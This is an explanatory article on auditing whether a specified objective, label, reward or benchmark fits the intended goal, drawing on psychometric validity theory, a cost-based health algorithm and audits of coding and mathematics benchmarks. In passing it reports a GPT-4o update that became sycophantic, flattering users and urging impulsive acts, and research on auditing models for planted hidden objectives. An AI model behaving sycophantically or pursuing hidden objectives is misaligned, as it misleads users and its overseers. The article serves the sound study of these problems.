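# How to audit whether a specified objective is the right target

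## What does it mean for an objective to be the right target?

Much of what people want from a machine, an employee or an institution is hard to measure, so they choose something measurable to work towards instead. A health system that wants to find the patients who most need care predicts what each patient will cost. A school district that wants to identify good teachers tracks their pupils' test scores. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make the same kind of choice when they pick a label for a model to predict, a reward for it to earn or written rules for it to follow. Auditing an objective means checking whether it represents what people wanted well enough. How well a system meets the objective is a separate question.

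Such an audit distinguishes three things that people often conflate. The *intended goal* is what the people responsible want the system to bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *specified objective* is the metric, label, written text or reward function (the rule that gives a learning system a number for each outcome or action) that they use to build or judge the system. The third is the system's behaviour, and its *performance* is how well that behaviour scores on the specified objective.

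Suppose a company runs a help-desk assistant, an AI model that answers customers who have a problem. Each customer's message opens a ticket, which closes when the assistant marks it as done or the customer hasn't replied for three days. The company scores the assistant on how many tickets it closes, but it wants problems solved, so that the printer prints again or the missing refund arrives. Closing a ticket and solving the problem usually go together. But a ticket also closes when a frustrated customer gives up and doesn't reply for three days, and it can stay open after the advice works because the customer writes back to ask about something else.

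The company can measure the gap between the assistant's behaviour and the specified objective by counting closed tickets. There is a second gap, between the specified objective and the intended goal, if closing a ticket doesn't always mean solving the problem. The *validity* of the objective is how small this second gap is for a stated use of the count. The company could instead telephone a sample of customers a week later and use their answers as a *reference measure*, a measurement independent of the objective and closer to the goal. But if the results were bad, the company couldn't tell from them alone whether the assistant was poor at closing tickets or was closing plenty of them without solving the problems.

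### Verification and validation

Software engineers call the two questions verification and validation. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, a textbook, takes their wording from the engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" An engineer verifies a product against its requirements, the list of things it must do. If one requirement is that a ticket closes after three days of silence, she can leave a ticket silent for three days and check whether it closes, but this test doesn't show whether the rule is sensible.

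The textbook remarks that a common definition, making sure that a system complies with its requirements, does not readily separate the two activities. A team that worked by this definition could leave the requirements themselves unexamined. NASA's software handbook avoids this by applying validation to the requirements. Before the main planning and building begin, engineers are to confirm that the requirements meet the needs of the system and the expectations of its users, in both normal and abnormal conditions, and that they introduce no unintended features. For the help desk, an abnormal condition might be a service failure that brings in ten thousand messages in an hour, most of which will go silent whatever the assistant does.

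An audit of the objective also differs from an alignment audit. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes alignment audits, in which investigators look inside and around a trained model for an objective that its developers did not want. In the paper's blind trial, three of four teams found an objective that colleagues had planted. An audit of the objective examines the metric, reward or document that people wrote down. It can begin before any model exists, and it can find fault with an objective that a model follows faithfully.

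### Qualities that nobody can observe

Validation is fairly easy when the customer can try the product and say whether it is what he wanted, but difficult when the goal is a quality nobody can inspect directly, like helpfulness, health need or good teaching. Psychologists faced this problem early because intelligence and anxiety can't be inspected directly either. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, they developed most of the concepts that auditors of objectives now use.

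Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a *construct*, an attribute that researchers postulate and assume to show itself in test performance. The established way to validate a test was to correlate it with a criterion, an outcome that everyone accepted as the standard. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks wants to know how well they will work, and if the scores predict that, he needs no theory of why. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with cases where no such standard exists. In one of their examples, researchers check a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. Questioning reveals that the psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test responses may be as good a sample of rigidity as that act. If the test and the psychiatrist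 agree, researchers can conclude that both pick up some common factor, but they have no reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the standard until someone has shown that it deserves to be.

The same caution applies to the telephone calls. A customer who says the assistant solved her problem may just be being polite, or may not yet have noticed that the fault is back. Her answer is closer to the goal than a closed ticket is, but it is still only a measurement of it.

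Cronbach and Meehl offered a web of predictions in place of a perfect standard. They called it a nomological network, meaning the set of laws that tie a construct to observable facts and to other constructs. They imagined a test proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. It correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation are negligible, which makes it fairly safe to reject the rival interpretation that the test measures academic aspiration. An auditor of the help desk could reason in the same way. If closed tickets reflect solved problems, customers whose tickets have closed should seldom return with the same complaint and should cancel their contracts less often than customers whose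 tickets stay open. The number of closures should not jump over a holiday weekend merely because people are away from their desks.

Some psychologists of the time thought this far too permissive. Anne Anastasi held that a test can only be validated against a specific criterion, and that any claim beyond the criterion is "pure speculation". A manager who took the same view of the help desk would say that the number of closed tickets measures only closed tickets. That position is consistent, but the manager could then no longer infer from a rising count that customers are better served. Cronbach and Meehl answered that people who use tests have to make predictions about new situations, and need constructs of some generality to do so. They also required anyone who claims that a test reflects a construct to make the steps of the inference explicit and public, and to give up the claim if negative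 results keep recurring.

Their account also allows a better standard to replace a poor one. People first judged heat by touch. They accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, and it later replaced touch because it proved more regular. An auditor may therefore start from an imperfect reference measure, provided that she treats it as provisional.

### Validity for a purpose

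The National Research Council's *Best Practices in Assessment of Research and Development Organizations* (2012) gives the familiar definition of validity as the extent to which an assessment measures what it claims to measure. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity applies to the meaning people give to test scores and the actions they base on that meaning, rather than to the test itself. His example is a test of subject knowledge with long, difficult questions. The heavy reading distorts the scores as a measure of subject knowledge, because poor readers will score too low. But the reading is relevant if an employer uses the same scores to predict success in a job that requires both the knowledge and a lot of reading.

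Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this view into a procedure. Whoever proposes to use a score lays out an argument containing the inferences and assumptions that lead from the score to a conclusion or decision. Validation tests whether that argument is complete and plausible, and more ambitious claims need more support. At the help desk, a manager who wants to know how many open tickets will be waiting on Monday morning can rely on the count of closures, because the inference is short. If the manager uses the same count to choose between two versions of the assistant, they also assume that the same share of closed tickets is solved under both versions, and the count doesn't support that assumption.

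### Deficiency and contamination

Psychologists who study work have terms for the ways a standard can go wrong. The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* distinguishes the *ultimate* criterion, which is everything that good performance consists of, from the *actual* criterion, which is what an organisation records. These correspond closely to the intended goal and the specified objective. An actual criterion is deficient when it leaves out part of the goal, and contaminated when it includes something that isn't part of it.

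The count of closed tickets has both faults. It is deficient because it doesn't reflect how long a repair lasts and leaves out customers who never write in. It is contaminated because it rises when customers give up or when an assistant splits one complaint into three tickets. Deficiency is harder to find. *Evaluating Criterion* notes that it includes aspects of the goal that nobody thought of when drawing up the criterion. An auditor who checks the count against the company's list of aims will therefore miss whatever the list omits.

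Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes a harmful case of contamination in the British welfare system. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department trained the algorithm to predict whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. That label covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. Independent investigators later found that the algorithm's error rates differed systematically by characteristics including age and disability. This finding does not by itself prove that the label caused the disparity, but the mixing of honest mistakes with fraud is an obvious possible cause.

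Messick, writing about testing, called the same two faults *construct underrepresentation* and *construct-irrelevant variance*, and held that both occur in every assessment. He divided the second into two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty makes some scores too low, as the long questions do for poor readers. Irrelevant easiness makes others too high, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. At the help desk, customers who write in a second language may need more messages before a ticket closes, while customers who dislike confrontation stop replying early, which makes the assistant look good.

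SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the American society of industrial and organisational psychologists, adds two faults from Brogden and Taylor's 1950 classification. In *scale unit bias*, the units are unequal, as when a forgotten password and a lost archive each count as one ticket. In *distortion*, the designers give sound components the wrong weights, as they would if they added speed to the help-desk score and weighted it so heavily that little else mattered. The text also describes a problem with collecting a reference measure. A supervisor who knows that an employee did well on an entrance test may rate him higher for that reason, which makes the test appear to predict good work. Someone who reviews help-desk conversations to judge whether the problem was solved should therefore not see whether the ticket closed.

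### The same ideas in computing

Computer scientists usually judge a predictive model by how well it predicts recorded outcomes in cases outside its training data. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argued that this practice overlooks an earlier step, in which developers turn a construct into something a computer can process, and that many of the harms described in the algorithmic fairness literature arise in that step. They proposed that developers document the step as social scientists do, using a *measurement model* to relate the construct to an observable property and a *measurement error model* to relate that property to the recorded number.

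Their simplest case is socioeconomic status. A researcher who uses income as a stand-in assumes that status *s* equals income *i* and that true income equals recorded income *î*, so *s* = *i* = *î*. Either assumption can fail without the other. The first fails for an artist with great wealth and a small income. The second failed in Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month that began with the date of the claim. Two monthly wages of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could fall within one such month, and the system then treated the claimant as earning £2,000 a month. For the help desk, the equations would be *solved* = *closed* and *closed* = *closed on record*. An engineer can test the second equation from the logs, but testing the first requires evidence from outside them.

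More data reduces random error but not systematic error. If *h* is a person's height and each reading is *ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*, where the errors *εₙ* are independent and average zero, then the mean of many readings approaches *h*. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their heights, men more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would give a precise but wrong answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' writing, treats random error as a problem of *reliability*, the consistency of repeated measurements, and systematic error as a problem of validity. A help-desk log that counts every abandoned ticket as a success is reliable because it makes the same error each time, but it is not a valid measure of success.

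Jacobs and Wallach divided construct validity into seven aspects. Researchers should ask whether the measurements look plausible (face validity), whether they cover the construct (content), whether they agree with measures already validated (convergent), whether they avoid capturing other constructs (discriminant), whether they predict related facts that were not used to produce them (predictive), whether they fit what people already know about the construct (hypothesis), and what follows from using them (consequential). The answers are matters of degree, and no single one is enough to determine whether the measurements are valid.

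Jacobs and Wallach tried the questions on software that infers teachers' effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. One respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Both cases come from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. They show which question exposes which failure, but two cases cannot show how often such software fails. Jacobs and Wallach also discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out undetected crimes and includes false arrests. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but that agreement would not be good evidence that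 the scores are accurate, because all the programs share the same fault. An auditor who checks closed tickets against the assistant's own reports of success makes the same mistake.

*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a system that uses past salary as a proxy for employee quality. Past salary also reflects what earlier employers were willing to pay, and to whom.

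### A bad measure or a mistaken goal

An objective can also be an accurate measure of something that people should not have wanted. Suppose the company improves its count until every closed ticket represents a solved problem. The assistant now solves the same printer fault forty times a day, and nobody repairs the printer software because each recurrence counts as another success. The company would have done better to aim for customers having no problems to report.

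Messick distinguished two causes of bad consequences in testing. If they arise because a test omits part of the construct or includes something foreign to it, testers have a measurement problem to investigate. If they follow from a valid description of people, the problem is one of social policy, and a better test will not remove it. An auditor can apply this distinction by imagining that the company could observe the intended goal perfectly and rewarded nothing else. If the harm would disappear, the objective was a bad measure of the goal. If it would remain, the goal itself needs reconsidering. The people concerned may disagree about what the goal should be, and Jacobs and Wallach urged them to debate it openly as a question of value instead of hiding it in a choice between formulas.

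In practice the two inquiries overlap. Coston points out that when an algorithm fails a validity test, its developers have to revisit how they formulated the problem, and may find that the data cannot support the task or that the task does not suit prediction. Most audit methods nevertheless take the intended goal as given and examine the measure. *Calibration* is agreement between a score and the average value of a reference measure among the cases with that score. *Predictive validity* is how well the objective, measured now, forecasts the outcome that people want later. *Variance analysis* splits the variation in scores into the parts caused by the construct, irrelevant causes and noise.

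## Why can a high score not show that the objective is right?

A performance test measures how closely a system's behaviour matches the specified objective. The result would be the same if the objective were a poor statement of what people wanted.

Suppose the help-desk company tries two assistants on 100 tickets each. Assistant A closes 90 tickets and solves 50 problems, while assistant B closes 80 and solves 75. The closure log records only closures, so A ranks first. At least 40 of A's closed tickets are unsolved, compared with at least 5 of B's, but the log doesn't distinguish them from the solved ones.

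Suppose a second company has the same assistants and log, but is about to shut its help desk and only wants the queue empty by Friday. Assistant A is better for this company, although B is better for the first. Both companies get 90 and 80 when they run the same test, because the calculation uses only the tickets and the rule for closing them. The result therefore can't show which company's goal the objective fits.

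Bayes' rule expresses the same point. Let *G* be the goal of solving problems, *Q* the goal of emptying the queue and *s* the test result. An outsider who doesn't know which goal the company has would revise her odds like this:

P(*G* | *s*) / P(*Q* | *s*) = [P(*s* | *G*) / P(*s* | *Q*)] × [P(*G*) / P(*Q*)]

The assistants and the log are the same in both cases, so *s* is equally likely under either goal and the first fraction on the right equals 1. The outsider ends with the odds she started with. Testing on 10,000 tickets wouldn't help her, because it would only give more precise estimates of the two closure rates.

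Someone who knows more than the log contains may still have reason to doubt a score. Suppose an assistant closes 99 of 100 tickets during a service failure that only an engineer at the data centre can repair. A manager who knows about the failure should doubt the count, though on an ordinary day the same count would look like excellent work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model after good test results, then withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account.

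OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

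Before the launch, OpenAI had run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. These looked good too, but their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so part of the test measured the same reaction that the training had rewarded. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained to earn thumbs-up will pass that part of the test because it flatters them.

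The Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process tracked it. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against users' positive reactions and launched the model.

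The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its reviews and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try models early in some cases.

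The episode does not prove that the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, each change had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Whatever the cause, the measurements before launch did not reveal the sycophancy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how companies train language models, estimated that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), he argued that having so many measurable components makes it easy to assume they cover everything. He also asked whether the new model might have been better for most conversations and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B averages may have been accurate, and the mistake was to treat average approval as the whole goal.

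The OpenAI testers' doubts deserved more weight than vague doubts usually do, because the testers knew the Model Spec well and were judging the model against it. Counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't measure how well a model follows the Spec. Still, this is easier to see in hindsight. A vague feeling is a weak reason to stop a launch when the measurements favour it, and testers will sometimes have the same feeling about a model that turns out fine.

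### Auditing a benchmark item by item

An auditor can also go through a benchmark's problems one at a time and ask whether a good answer would pass and a bad one would fail. People seldom do this until something forces them to, because they tend to blame the system for a low score. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes how researchers built a test suite for AI agents that revive old software. They found 28 defects in the programs that graded the agents' work, and they had first blamed the model for all but one. In 24 cases, the grader had rejected correct work.

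The best-known audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability made of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A developer had already fixed each bug and added tests to the project. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies those tests, which it can't see. The intended goal is to repair the bug, but the specified objective is to satisfy tests that a developer wrote for one particular repair.

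OpenAI put together SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 problems, with three experts on each, and threw out the faulty ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had flawed tests or descriptions.

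In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a valid fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, a developer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function together, and the tests check all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Another 5.1% had various other flaws.

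The audit also found that scores can be too high. GPT-5.2, a newer model, solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, so the model had evidently learned about it in training. This is Messick's irrelevant easiness. The benchmark counted all 31 solutions as correct, and they looked suspicious only because engineers had read the problems and judged their difficulty.

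The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited problems, not to all 500. OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, and faulty tests make models fail, so faulty problems were bound to be common among them. If the auditors were right, about 82 problems are flawed, or 16% of the full set. This is a minimum because the audit did not examine the other 362.

An earlier estimate shows how much the error rate depends on assumptions about the unexamined problems. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They estimated an error rate of 6% for the whole benchmark by applying the rate from their sample to the other unsolved problems, and 10% by also applying it to problems that only one or two systems had solved. They assumed the remaining problems were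 sound. OpenAI's later count is well above 10%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published their estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its *SWE-bench Verified* still gives the error rate as 5–10%.

Another drawback of selecting problems by failure is that it finds tests that are too strict but overlooks those that are too lenient, because a problem whose tests accept bad fixes looks like one that models can solve.

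OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audited this benchmark as well. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher who made the final decisions counted 200 as broken (27.4% of the whole set). Software engineers, five to each task, reviewed the same 286 and counted 249 (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

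These percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, with the 445 unflagged tasks counted as sound. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed those 445 in depth, so the true share is higher if the filter missed faults. Some of the faults are very small. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

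*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the same benchmark. The most common fault was lenient tests. One task asks for a change that lets people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so neither checks the change. The post relies heavily on the judgement of Claude, a language model, and its author appears to have worked alone, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's reviews about any single task. But its random selection did not favour strict tests. OpenAI's reviewers disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers named as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

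Even in mathematics, where a program can compare a model's answer with the known solution, people have to supply that solution, and they make mistakes. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred very difficult problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced it in *FrontierMath* and reported that a second review of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians and other staff then checked the flags by hand, and the final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

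The reviewers in 2024 drew their sample at random, which made it representative but didn't help them find errors in it. The benchmark grew between the two reviews, which may explain part of the difference, but the first reviewers probably also missed many errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected set, as expected if right answers had been marked wrong. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the uncorrected FrontierMath was still nearly as useful for choosing the best model, but it would have led people to underestimate how much mathematics AI could do.

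Other auditors have tried to remove the bias at the start. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,265 usable tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. The auditing models had no access to data on how often other models passed a task. They also had to demonstrate each suspected error by running code, for instance by writing a different fix and showing that the tests rejected it. Running the code settles whether the tests reject the fix, but whether the fix is reasonable remains a matter of judgement.

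### Would a broader set of tests be enough?

Running a wider range of tests will not expose a bad objective if they all measure that same objective. Suppose the help-desk company tries system A on weekend tickets, tickets in Spanish and last year's archive, and it closes 88%, 91% and 90% of them. The company has learned that A closes tickets reliably in varied conditions. But all three figures count closures, and they would be the same if every customer had given up.

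If the company instead telephoned the customers behind all 200 tickets and everyone answered truthfully, 50 of A's customers and 75 of B's would report a solved problem. The standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, so even this small survey would very probably rank the two systems correctly, while a log of a million closures could not.

The survey can contain some errors and still rank A and B correctly. If a fifth of the customers who still have a problem politely say that all is well, A's figure rises to 60 and B's to 80, so B still comes first. But suppose A is charming, and 30 of its 50 unhelped customers say they are satisfied, while B's customers answer truthfully. A now gets 80 and B gets 75, because the charm that makes customers stop complaining, and so closes tickets, has also distorted the survey. A new measure is independent of the objective only if the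 things that inflate the objective don't inflate the new measure too. Thumbs-up clicks in an A/B test failed this condition for GPT-4o, and training a model to get more of these clicks could make them a worse measure than before, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

An additional test has to be independent of the objective and also sensitive to the part of the goal that the objective may have missed. OpenAI's mathematics and coding evaluations did not depend on whether users liked the model, but they could not detect flattery, because a flattering model can do algebra as well as a frank one. The same requirement applies to benchmarks for reward models, which learn from human judgements to supply a reward.

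The move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro shows how a second test can repeat the faults of the first. Both took their tests from changes that developers had made to real projects, and OpenAI observed that developers write such tests to check one specific change. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents with DeepSWE, a benchmark with handwritten checks for each task. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook a rival that scored 73. This shows that the choice of benchmark affected the ranking, but not which ranking was right. DeepSWE had faults too. *Veritas* (2026) removed one block of changes from the correct solution to each of 106 tasks and ran the official checks. In 36 tasks the incomplete solution received full marks.

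METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used a more independent measure in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's code, reviewed 296 fixes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

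METR also had maintainers review fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The two teams asked different questions, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that most of the problems it audited had flawed tests. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject some correct fix, while METR's maintainers judged fixes that models had actually written, many of which may have been wrong anyway. METR's sample was also very small.

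The maintainers' decisions are closer to the goal of useful code than the tests are, but they are not the goal itself. The models had one attempt each and couldn't revise their work after criticism, as human developers normally do. Some of the rejected fixes broke other code or failed to repair the bug, while others only departed from the project's style, which a company that wants working code for its own use might reasonably accept.

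## Does a given score mean the same thing in every case?

Weather forecasters can check their work by counting how many of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain were wet. If about 70% were, the forecasts are well calibrated. Developers run the same check on a predictive model by comparing its scores with the recorded target, the outcome they trained it to predict. A model can pass this check even if the target is poor, because the developers are comparing the scores with the same target they used to train the model.

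An auditor of the objective keeps the scores but compares them with a reference measure. For each score *s* and each group of cases *g*, she estimates

E[reference | score = *s*, group = *g*]

which is the average value of the reference among the cases in group *g* that received score *s*. If this average differs between groups, equal scores stand for unequal amounts of what people want. The procedure has six steps.

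1. Write down what an ideal score would measure. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide from the University of Chicago's business school, puts this before any work with the data. According to TechTarget, the guide recommends a table that lists each algorithm's ideal target, its actual target and the risk of bias.
2. Choose a reference measure that is closer to the ideal, and choose groups in which the link between the objective and the goal might differ.
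3. Sort the cases into bands of similar score, and draw a random sample from each group in each band.
4. Measure the reference for every sampled case, and hide the score from whoever does the measuring.
5. Calculate the average reference value for each group in each band, with a margin of error. Do the same for the recorded target.
6. Compare the groups within each band, and work out which decisions the differences would change.

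Suppose the help-desk company now scores each new ticket by the predicted percentage chance that the assistant will close it. Human staff follow up on every ticket that scores below 70. The company suspects that customers with complicated faults give up more easily, so it separates them from customers with simple faults. It then calls 200 customers from each group at two scores.

| Score | Type of fault | Customers called | Tickets closed | Problems solved, according to the customer |
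|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Simple | 200 | 180 (90%) | 170 (85%) |
| 90 | Complicated | 200 | 180 (90%) | 110 (55%) |
| 60 | Simple | 200 | 120 (60%) | 112 (56%) |
| 60 | Complicated | 200 | 120 (60%) | 64 (32%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated to closures in both groups, but at a score of 90, customers with simple faults report a solution 30 percentage points more often than customers with complicated ones. The margin of error is about 8.5 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Errors in predicting closures don't explain the gap either, because the closure rates match. A closed ticket is weaker evidence of a solved problem when the fault is complicated. If the closure rates had also differed, the auditor would have needed to find out how much of the gap came from the model's errors. Auditors also use calibrated scores in a separate test, which compares prediction losses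 to see whether a score captures the wrong construct.

A complicated fault with a score of 90 is about as likely to be solved as a simple fault with a score of 60, but staff ignore the complicated fault and follow up the simple one. The company would have missed this problem if it had pooled the groups. Across all tickets, customers report a solution for 70% of those that score 90 and 44% of those that score 60, so a higher score looks like a better result.

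Comparing groups can't detect an objective that is equally poor for everyone. If only 55% of customers in each group had reported a solution at a score of 90, the groups would match. The auditor could still see that 55 is far below 90, but only because the score and the reference are both percentages of tickets. The auditor can't compare them directly when the score predicts dollars and the reference counts illnesses. The audit also finds differences only between groups that somebody thought to separate.

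### Predicted cost and actual illness

The best-known audit of this kind examined an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' health. The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

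The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

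The researchers studied primary care patients at this large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured. The algorithm did well on its recorded target, cost, so an auditor who checked only that target would have found little sign of bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

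The goal was to find people with complex health needs, so Obermeyer and colleagues used the number of active chronic conditions as a reference. If *H* is that number and *R* is the risk score, the score means the same for both groups when

E[*H* | *R*, white] = E[*H* | *R*, Black]

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions on average than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8). The researchers also ran experiments to rule out a large effect of the programme itself on patients' health. Help given in response to a score can change the outcome used to check it, a problem that Zhang and Coston (2026) call decision dependency in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*

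The explanation was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers cite earlier work on possible reasons, including poor transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls this *label choice bias*, the gap between the ideal target (need for care) and the actual target (cost of care).

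To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, each with a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. They trained each on two-thirds of the sample and tested it on the rest. The table shows what the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each new score accounted for.

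| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, so a developer could have defended any of the three. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The highest share, 26.7%, was still far below the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation swapped patients according to the illnesses they turned out to have, which the new algorithm had to predict, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better label would achieve.

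Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% there would have been if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of the score. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors chose from a list that the cost label had already shaped, and other administrative rules limited who could enrol.

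The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the method the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

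That result shows that developers can fix a label without a new statistical technique. It is weaker evidence that the new score measures need correctly. If the health part of the index was a count of chronic conditions, as it was in the researchers' own experiments, they judged the new objective by a measure it already included. An auditor would want to check the new score against something else, such as later hospital admissions or a doctor's assessment of need.

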